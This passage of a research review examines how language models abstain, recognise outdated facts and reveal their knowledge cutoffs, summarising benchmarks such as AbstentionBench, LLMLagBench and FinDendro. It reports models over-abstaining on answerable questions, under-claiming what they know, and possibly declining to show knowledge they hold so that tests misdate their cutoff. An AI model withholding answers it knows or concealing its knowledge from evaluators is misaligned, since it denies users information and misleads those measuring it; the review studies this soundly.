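The index needs more questions than accuracy does to give a stable result, and it ranks models less consistently. Across eight test settings, its rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.87 for accuracy. Pan and colleagues argue that the other scores are consistent mostly because of accuracy and abstention rates, and that the index compares more favorably once they remove those influences. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and SimpleQA's questions have settled answers, so the scores do not show how well current models choose which questions to decline when facts change.

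### Questions that should not get a definite answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, start from the question instead of from what a particular model knows. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. These fall into six types:

- Answer unknown: nobody has established the answer, as with an unsolved problem.
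- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, such as that some leopards have wings.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal opinion.
- Underspecified context: the problem lacks a necessary detail, such as a patient's symptoms.
- Underspecified intent: the wording leaves open what the user means, such as which country.

Their broad definition of abstention includes approximate answers with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff, so the dated answer with a warning would count as abstention here, though probably not on SimpleQA. A small language model grades the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

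The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstained when it should have. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion weights and 68% with 405 billion. Training for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made a large difference in two cases.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
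|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from Qwen 2.5 32B | Yes | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 81% | 46% |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 80% | 66% |

The two derived models became more accurate but lost 28 and 20 points of recall. They often invented the missing details of a problem. They frequently expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal indication of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

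Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning training weakens abstention because it rewards verifiably correct answers, which would be another example of training that encourages guessing. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the drop itself. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose last training stage uses such rewards, and that stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1 did about as well as most models without reasoning training. Reasoning training can clearly weaken abstention, but how much seems to depend on how developers do it.

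The results on stale questions need particular care. For one dataset, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of its reference answers and labelled a question as calling for abstention if the answer had changed. A model cannot know which answers changed in those two months. If it warns that every office-holder may have changed, it gets no credit for the warnings about people who stayed in office. The researchers used the same window for every model, so if an answer changed after an older model's cutoff but before October 2024, the model was still expected to know it. On this dataset, more accurate models abstained less well. Tülu's training increased the abstention counted as needless on stale questions, but some of that may have been reasonable caution.

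Some evidence suggests that the effect of reasoning persists in newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images, including some that a robot should not simply carry out. Raising the reasoning effort made the model abstain less often, and smaller versions abstained about as often as the full one. However, these were not factual questions, and other recent models abstain often even at high effort.

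### What over-abstention costs

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Every question offered "I abstain from answering" as an option. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

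The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was available. Wilcox and colleagues label all such abstentions false, which is too harsh where the model did not know the answer, since abstaining was then the honest choice. The shares of right and wrong answers help show what each model gained and lost by abstaining. The shares given here are approximate because they were calculated from the published totals.

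| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

When ChatGPT Astra answered, it was right more than nine times in ten. If its knowledge is similar to that of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, declining questions lost it about 24 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 39 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if errors do serious harm, but not for a researcher who will check every suggestion against the original paper. The questions were generated automatically and no Arctic scientist checked them, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

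Training can improve or ruin this trade-off. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same scoring rule as the *Nature* paper, which gives c points (t in the *Nature* paper) for a safe fallback such as abstaining. The rule often failed when used directly as a reward. In a maze task, a program could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. With one standard training method, the program learned to always retreat at every fallback reward they tried from 0.3 upwards. Once a program retreats almost every time, it has hardly any successes to learn from.

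Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of the success rate falls without limit as successes become rarer, so the pressure to attempt problems never fades. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced successes by only 3.1 percentage points. Declining the same number of problems at random would have reduced successes by about 15 points, assuming that the ordinary model attempted every problem. A program can check a mathematical answer, but training on changing facts needs reference answers that someone keeps up to date.

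### Errors that resemble knowledge

A model can learn to abstain selectively only if its internal activity differs between the answers it should give and those it should withhold. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this difference is very small for some errors.

The researchers separated errors by whether the model had relied on an association with the subject of the question. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. It may also say that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland without relying on any such association. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked information from the subject's name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities by more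 than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as associated.

In Llama 3 8B, the internal activity behind associated errors largely overlapped with the activity behind correct answers. AUROC measures how well a detector separates errors from correct answers. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The various detectors tested scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

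Training the model to abstain had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors. But it also declined 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

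Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, so a subject's obscurity is a poor warning sign of these errors. They made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

### Are stale answers the harder kind?

"Keir Starmer" seems like a hard answer to catch. The model strongly associates the name with a famous office, and with a May cutoff it recalls the name in October just as it would have in June, when the answer was correct. The only difference is the date in the prompt. This is an inference from the results of Cheang and colleagues, who did not test stale answers separately.

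Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They asked six open models with up to 9 billion parameters about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and used dated Wikidata records to identify which answers had changed after each model's cutoff. Existing measures of correctness, uncertainty and consistency barely separated changed facts from unchanged ones, with average AUROC scores of 0.49 to 0.56.

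This result is less damning than it looks, because the models also got many unchanged facts wrong, and a good measure of doubt should respond to those errors too. A more direct result comes from entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Some outdated answers named people who had left office before the cutoff, as if a model with a May 2026 cutoff said "Rishi Sunak". A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy failed to flag 55% of these answers, and the model was more certain of 31% of them than of its typical correct answer. The figures do not cover people who were still in office at the cutoff, like Starmer, though a model would presumably be at least as confident about them.

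Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity to recognise changed facts. It scored 0.80 to 0.93, using a signal almost unrelated to correctness or uncertainty. The signal cannot be knowledge of the successor, who was appointed after the training text ended, and the study does not establish where it comes from. Stale answers therefore seem to be among the harder errors to detect for methods that look for general doubt, but not for one that looks specifically for change. Elbadry and colleagues did not train a model to abstain, so we do not know whether such training could use the signal.

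Even a formula that uses no information from inside the model outperformed the measures of doubt. It estimates the chance that a fact has changed as 1 − e^(−ky), where k is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and y is the number of years since. For the UK prime minister in October, the formula gives a 19% chance of a change, in line with the earlier crude estimate. Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that could look up only 20% of the answers. The classifier found 63% of the outdated answers, the formula 49% and entropy 45%.

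If a model declined every question with such a warning sign, and the chance of a changed answer was 19%, it would withhold about four right answers for each stale one it avoided. If the model instead searches the web when it detects the warning sign, or adds a date and a caveat to its reply, the user still gets the four right answers.

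## Testing knowledge by date to find where it ends

The formula for the chance that a fact has changed uses the number of years since a model's training text ended. That end date is hard to establish from outside, and recognizing a stale answer requires a current one to compare it with. To deal with these problems, some tests of changing facts use questions about the present and regularly revised reference answers. Others use questions about dated events to find the point where a model's knowledge of them ends.

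### Questions whose answers change

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built FreshQA, an early test of the first kind. It has 600 questions in four groups:

- Never-changing: what breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing, where an answer usually lasts several years: how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
- Fast-changing, where it usually lasts a year or less: which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize.
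- False-premise: in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, a tournament he was not allowed to play.

A question about who is UK prime minister falls between the slow and fast groups, because the office changes hands every two years or so. Questions can move between groups. In 2023, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if he remarried. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, gave each question a date for its next review, and promised regular updates. They ask researchers to use the latest version soon after its release.

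FreshQA has two grades, relaxed and strict. A reply passes the relaxed grade if its main answer is right, even if it contains small errors elsewhere. It fails the strict grade if any claim in it is false or out of date. A reply that named Andy Burnham as prime minister but gave the wrong date for his taking office would pass only the relaxed grade. The strict grade allows a warning about the model's cutoff only if the fact has evidently not changed since. "Keir Starmer as of May 2026" would therefore fail both grades in October.

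As with plain accuracy, "I don't know" earns no credit under either grade. In April 2023, GPT-4 got no more than 15% of the questions about fast-changing or recent facts right under either grade, but it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. A right answer can also come from outdated knowledge. When Vu and colleagues were writing, *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could name the current winner without knowing about the later award.

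### Looking up the current answer

Revising hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, take the answers from Wikidata, a public database, when the test is run. Their benchmark, DyKnow, covers 130 facts about the leaders of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 organisations. For each fact, a program fetches the current and earlier answers, with the dates when each was valid. The list for Cristiano Ronaldo's team begins with Al-Nassr from 2023 and Manchester United from 2021 to 2022.

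DyKnow uses the earlier answers to separate stale replies from invented ones, and labels each reply as up to date, outdated or irrelevant. In December 2023, GPT-4 named the current politician for 87% of the positions, a former one for 12%, and neither for 1%.

The scoring is generous, however. DyKnow asks each question in three wordings and counts the fact as up to date if any of them produces the current answer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gave different answers to different wordings of 75% of the questions, so it often had more than one chance to be right. The "irrelevant" label also covers both invented answers and abstentions. The chat models had to reply with only a name, so they could not warn that an answer might be out of date.

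Newer projects also generate the questions automatically. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) builds them from databases that record when each entry was valid. It checks the dates in a model's explanation as well as the final answer, so it can catch a model that names the right person but gives the wrong date of appointment.

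*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to write and check multiple-choice questions from the previous day's news. One run in March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21, while RealTime QA, an older news quiz, adds about 30 a week. Each set has a signature that records the model, its settings and the time of generation, so that nobody compares scores from different sets by mistake. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the questions clear. Some of the questions they rejected needed no recent knowledge, such as one asking when the boxer George Foreman was born.

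### When the reference answer is out of date

A benchmark that still had "Keir Starmer" as its reference answer in October 2026 would mark "Andy Burnham" wrong and penalise the better-informed model.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for this problem in five widely used benchmarks. One of them, SelfAware, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. The researchers picked out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the benchmarks' reference answers and eight models' replies. All percentages in the table are shares of the time-sensitive questions only.

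| Benchmark | Year | Reference answer out of date | GPT-4o mini current but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. If they were right, GPT-4o mini would have known the current answer to almost every Natural Questions question with an expired reference, although the model's stated cutoff was almost two years earlier. Human checkers accepted only about 90% of the answers the automated search found, so the number of expired references is also uncertain, but expired references are clearly a problem.

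BoolQ adds another difficulty because it supplies a passage with each question, and the passage may be as old as the reference answer. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the references. With the passages, they matched the references more often, by 12 percentage points. The model was answering from the passages, and its answers were scored as correct when they repeated old information.

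### LLMLagBench

The correct answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" changes with every handover, so the reference answer has to be updated. Adding a date avoids this problem, because "Who became UK prime minister on 20 July 2026?" will always have the same answer. Unless it guesses well, a model can answer correctly only if its training text includes something written on or after that day. A long series of dated questions should therefore show where a model's knowledge ends.

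Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, built a series of this kind:

1. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by story.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from stories that several outlets had covered.
3. The researchers checked all the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They kept a question about who was shot dead near a hotel in New York on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare) but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which anyone could have answered years earlier.
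4. Each tested model answers every question without web search. The prompt tells it not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it does not know.
5. DeepSeek-V3 gives 2 points if the reply contains all the main ideas of the reference answer, 1 if it contains some and 0 if it contains none. In a separate pass, it identifies abstentions and evasive replies.
6. An algorithm searches the scores, in order of date, for sudden changes in their average.

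On a sample of 500 questions, DeepSeek-V3's grades agreed well with those of two people (0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It still makes some errors, and might accept as reasonable a model's reply that George Foreman is alive as of 2025 when the question asks when he died. Lucky guesses also add points, since some questions, such as who won a tennis match, have only two possible answers. One model got full marks on 8% of the questions about events after its cutoff.

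### How the algorithm finds a drop

The algorithm, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), divides a series into segments so that the scores within each segment are close to that segment's average. Adding segments never worsens the fit, so PELT applies a penalty for each boundary, or changepoint. It selects the division with the lowest sum of the fitting error and the penalties.

Take ten invented scores in order of date: 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. A common way to measure the fit is to take each score's distance from its segment's average, square it, and add up the squares. With a penalty of 2 for each changepoint, the best division for each number of changepoints costs:

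| Division | Sum of squares | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changepoint | 6.90 | 0 | 6.90 |
| One, after the sixth score | 2.08 | 2 | 4.08 |
| Two, after the sixth and eighth scores | 1.83 | 4 | 5.83 |

A single changepoint gives the lowest sum of error and penalty, so the algorithm reports a drop after the sixth score, from an average of 1.67 to 0.25. The lone 1 near the end does not justify another boundary. With a penalty of 5, the algorithm would find no change in this series, and with a penalty near zero it would mark almost every fluctuation as a change.

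Ten scores allow 512 possible divisions, which a computer could check one by one, but 1,713 scores allow far too many. PELT works through the series from the start and keeps the best division up to each point. It discards, or prunes, any earlier changepoint that can no longer be part of the best division. It still finds the same division it would have found by checking every possibility.

Pęzik and colleagues chose the PELT algorithm because it does not assume that a model has a single cutoff. However, it can detect a drop in a model's scores only if the model knows some of the answers to begin with. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 points and abstained on 87% of the questions, so the algorithm found no changepoint.

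### What models do after the drop

Models differ greatly in how they respond to questions about events after their last changepoint. The four here all date from 2025.

| Model | Last changepoint | Average score, first segment | Average score, last segment | Abstained, first segment | Abstained, last segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 29% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | January 2025 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 7% | 77% |
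| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 6% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.4% | 13% |

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 in the last segment, so at most 19% of its replies earned any points. It attempted 68% of the questions, which means that at least 49% of all questions in the segment received an answer that earned nothing. By the same calculation, the figure is at least 73% for Gemma 3 4B and at most 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

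Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions in its last segment, but that figure overstates how well it recognises the end of its knowledge, because it also declined 29% of the questions from the years it knew best. Grok 4's abstention rate rose slightly more, from 7% to 77%. The models' last segments also cover different lengths of time. Gemma's begins in January 2024, although Google states a cutoff of August 2024, so some of its wrong answers are about events that its training text may have covered.

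### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

A model can have three different cutoffs: the date its developer states, the date it gives when asked, and the date at which its scores drop. Pęzik and colleagues report all three for Grok 4, from xAI, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 (the paper gives both) | November 2024 and January 2025 |
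| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

xAI's date for Grok 4 fits the test results, and the model's own date is about a year too early. For GPT-OSS-120B, the measured cutoff is ten months before the stated one, and the self-reported date is two years earlier again. Neither model acted as if its own date were true. Grok 4 went on answering questions about 2024 correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B scored as well on events of 2022 as on those of 2021.

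Pęzik and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge effectively ends in September 2023. But its average score declined gradually, from 0.75 for 2021 and 0.79 for 2022 to 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The score for 2024 is still more than twice the score for 2025. OpenAI's stated date could be correct if the training text contained only a little about 2024. PELT has to place its boundaries at particular dates, so it can make a gradual decline look sudden.

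Earlier changepoints need even more caution. Claude Sonnet 4's average first fell in February 2023, from 1.25 to 0.93. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its first stage of training ended around then and that later stages added less recent text. But models from at least nine developers, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, also have a changepoint that month. The developers may have used some of the same web data, or the questions about later months may be harder.

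The questions vary in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 1.34 in July 2021 to 0.79 in August, then rose to 1.39 in September. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same one-month dip. All three models are unlikely to have lacked training text from the same month, so a drop that many unrelated models share is weak evidence about how any one of them was trained.

### The newest models on the leaderboard

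Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues also keep a live *LLMLagBench* leaderboard. In late August 2026, the newest models on it were released in November and December 2025. The table shows how the scores of three recent models fell, with their stated cutoffs in brackets.

| Month of the events | GPT-5 (September 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
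| June 2024 | 1.46 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| August 2024 | 0.89 | 1.82 | 1.32 |
| October 2024 | 0.36 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| December 2024 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| February 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| April 2025 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| June 2025 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Pro goes from nearly full knowledge to none in about three months, close to its stated cutoff. GPT-5's scores start falling in July 2024 and take about five months to approach zero. Claude Opus 4.5's main drop comes in January 2025, seven months before its stated training cutoff. Even for May 2025, Anthropic's more cautious "reliable" date for this model, it scored only 0.14.

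The questions end in October 2025, so the leaderboard could not find where the newest models' knowledge ends even if it included them. Claude Opus 5, with a stated cutoff of May 2026, should know about events throughout the period. PELT would find no final drop, and the result would show only that the model's knowledge extends at least to October 2025. Finding where it ends would take questions about events well into the summer of 2026.

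An approximate cutoff date is enough for some purposes. Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, and also tested it with cutoffs known only to within a year either way. For that test, they kept only the training facts whose label was the same for every possible cutoff, which left 71% of them. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

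### Why knowledge fades unevenly

The decline is gradual partly because, when developers collect the training text, the web still has little about the last few months before the cutoff. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts generated by GPT-4.1, whose reported cutoff is 1 June 2024. The collection contained 232 deaths dated to 2024, but the monthly count fell sharply, to fewer than 20 in June and each month after.

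Changing facts pose a further problem because old versions of the same page stay in the training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared newspaper articles with Wikipedia pages. Newspapers add new articles each day and leave old ones as they were, but Wikipedia pages change, so a page about an office has a version with each holder's name.

The researchers used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Text similar to what the model saw often in training has low perplexity. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They found the month whose versions the model predicted best, which they call its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method needs the model's word probabilities, so it works best with open models.

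As expected, models whose web data ended in early 2020 were worse at predicting *New York Times* articles published from about that time onward. More surprisingly, the RedPajama model best predicted versions of Wikipedia from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. The first is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. The 2023 collections of Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, included copies of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, often on other websites. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023.

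The second cause is deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training. It can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate in the training data. Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a public collection of training text, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The Pythia model trained on the full Pile best predicts versions from that month. A second Pythia model, trained after the extra copies were removed, best predicts versions from an earlier date.

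An outdated answer does not show that a model's training text ends before the fact changed. GPT-J said that Ronaldo played for Real Madrid, which he left in 2018, and Mousavi and colleagues concluded that it had learned this from data collected before then. But GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which includes Wikipedia from March 2020, when he was at Juventus. An up-to-date answer is fairly good evidence that the training text extends past the change.

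van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the perplexity method to newer open models. Across 13 models, old and new, its dates differed from the end of the training data by an average of 2.7 years. They propose using verb tense instead. A model completes a phrase such as "In 2021 there", and its apparent current year is the first one for which "is", "are" or "will" is more likely than "was" or "were". This came within about 10 months on average. A version that also names the month did slightly better overall but dated one model to January 2029.

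For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the methods give very different dates:

| What the date describes | Date |
|---|---|
| Meta's stated cutoff | December 2023 |
| Cutoff the model reports | December 2023 |
| Change of verb tense, by month | April 2023 |
| Drop in accuracy on dated news | March 2023 |
| Wikipedia versions the model predicts best | May 2019 |

The last date may not be an error, because van Adrichem and colleagues were looking for the end of the training data, while Cheng and colleagues were looking for the version of Wikipedia that a model knows best. For a fact that changes, the best-known version may matter more. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2026. It could easily have learned that Burnham took office on 20 July and still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked who the prime minister is, because far more of its text was written while Starmer was in office.

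Some loss of accuracy over time may not come from missing facts. *Are LLMs Prescient?* asked models to predict the outcomes of news events from 2020 to 2024. Their performance fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple choice. It also declined when the prompt contained the exact answer. Newer text may be harder for an older model to read, in which case a falling score doesn't measure only what the model has learned.

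### Knowledge that a test does not bring out

LLMLagBench gives "I don't know" zero points, the same score as a wrong answer. This is harmless if the model really doesn't know. But developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training text extends beyond that date.

Suppose a model knows enough to average 1.4 points on questions about events up to June 2026, but has learned to decline 95% of those about events after December 2025. Its average for the first half of 2026 would be about 0.07, and PELT would place the cutoff in December. That date would reflect the model's habit of abstaining and be six months earlier than the actual end of its knowledge.

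Pęzik and colleagues record abstention rates and note that Grok 4's rose sharply just as its scores fell. They infer that the model stops answering close to where its data end. The same pattern would appear if Grok 4 knew about later events but declined to discuss them, since abstentions lower the scores. xAI's stated date makes the first explanation more likely, but the curve alone isn't enough to rule out the second. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.5's early drop. A second pass in which the model has to answer, like the one Pan and colleagues use for the Refusal Index, would help. If the forced answers were right more often than guessing would explain, the model knew about some of the events it had declined to discuss.

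A model can also give an outdated answer even though it knows the newer one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so thousands of places now belong to a different province. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on this reform. They asked which province an old address belongs to, then asked again with a date after the reform, and again with the reform named. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it got at least half of the addresses right when the question named the reform.

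Of the at least 20 models that passed, 14 named only the new province in answer to at most 11% of the plain questions. Adding a date raised this share to as much as 100%. Small open models that did not know of the reform got at most 5% right with any version of the question, so the wording was not simply giving the answer away. A tester who used only the plain question would have concluded that many of the 14 had never learned of the reform.

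The old answers are partly understandable, since the plain questions used the names of districts that no longer exist. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also did well without help on the larger provinces, each naming the correct successor for all 29 that had merged into a province with a different name.

Where the date appeared also mattered. In a follow-up on 80 addresses that omitted the province, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned off reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When they turned reasoning on and put an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Telling a model that it is October 2026 may not be enough for it to use the latest name it has learned.

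## Comparing what models say they know with what they know

A model can be badly wrong about when its knowledge ends. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the cutoff that OpenAI states. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a model may report a cutoff that is too early and still invent events from long after its training ended. Even an accurate date is a crude summary, because knowledge fades unevenly. A finer test takes one fact at a time and compares whether the model says it knows the fact with whether it answers correctly. A model under-claims if it denies knowing facts that it gets right, and over-claims if it says it knows facts that it gets wrong.

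*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FinDendro, to make this comparison. The paper focuses on backtests, in which researchers test a forecasting method on past periods. A model that "predicts" the inflation rate of June 2023 may be recalling it from its training data, which would make it look much better at forecasting than it is. Asking the model what it recalls would be an easy safeguard if its answers were reliable.

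### One fact, four prompts

FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They cover monthly figures such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate. Each question names a month, so its answer does not change. Qian and colleagues use the figure published at the time and ignore later revisions.

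Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, the candidate answers are 2.8%, 3.0% (the correct answer), 3.2% and 3.4%.

| Prompt | Task for the model | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Say what inflation was in June 2023 | The four values |
| Recall | Recall the figure from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict the figure | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
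| Dated prediction | Assume that today is 31 May 2023, then predict the figure | The same as for Predict |

In the last three prompts, the model chooses a single letter that gives both its claim about whether it knows and its answer. Every "I do not know" option includes a value, so the model still gives an answer when it chooses one.

A model can get some of these questions right without remembering anything, by choosing the value closest to last month's. This fails for June 2023, because inflation was 4.0% in May and the closest option is 3.4%. But it works for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues leave those out when they measure accuracy. The Federal Reserve's decisions have a similar problem, since "unchanged" is right in 78% of months. For these, the researchers average the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores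 only a third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which blind guessing scores about 27%. A model can still beat that without remembering the answer, for example by extending a trend.

### Errors in both directions

Qian and colleagues tested four large models, all from 2025 or earlier, and two small Qwen models. In this table, accuracy comes from the plain value question, and claims of knowledge come from the recall prompt. The third column of figures was calculated from published totals, which cover only the four large models.

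| Model | Right | Claimed to know, all facts | Claimed to know, controlled facts | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | about 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | about 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | about 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | about 52% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | – | 40% | 30% |
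| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | – | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know less than it did. It got 76% of the 1,340 controlled facts right but claimed to know only about 45% of them, and it was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. Across all the facts, it claimed to know 38%, but comparing that figure with 76% somewhat exaggerates the gap because the two cover different sets of facts.

The two Qwen models over-claimed, saying they knew roughly 70% of the facts when their accuracy was not far above guessing. Qwen3 8B was right 38% of the time when it claimed to know a value and 31% of the time when it denied knowing. Among facts from the same period, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

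Comparing facts from the same period matters because a model could otherwise look self-aware just by denying knowledge of everything recent. In this comparison, GPT-4o's claims are the most informative. It was right 39 percentage points more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it said it didn't. The difference was 18 points for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Models under-claimed most on share prices. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time, and GPT-4o claimed to know none but got a third right. The large models' claims were much closer to their accuracy on the Federal Reserve's decisions. Llama 3.3 70B over-claimed on economic figures such as inflation, claiming to know 53% but getting 32% right.

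### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

Because the facts are dated, Qian and colleagues can also compare when a model stops getting them right with when it stops claiming to know them. They define the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters to reduce noise, is more than halfway from chance to its 2015–2020 level. They define the end of its claims as the last quarter in which it claims to know the facts at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

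| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

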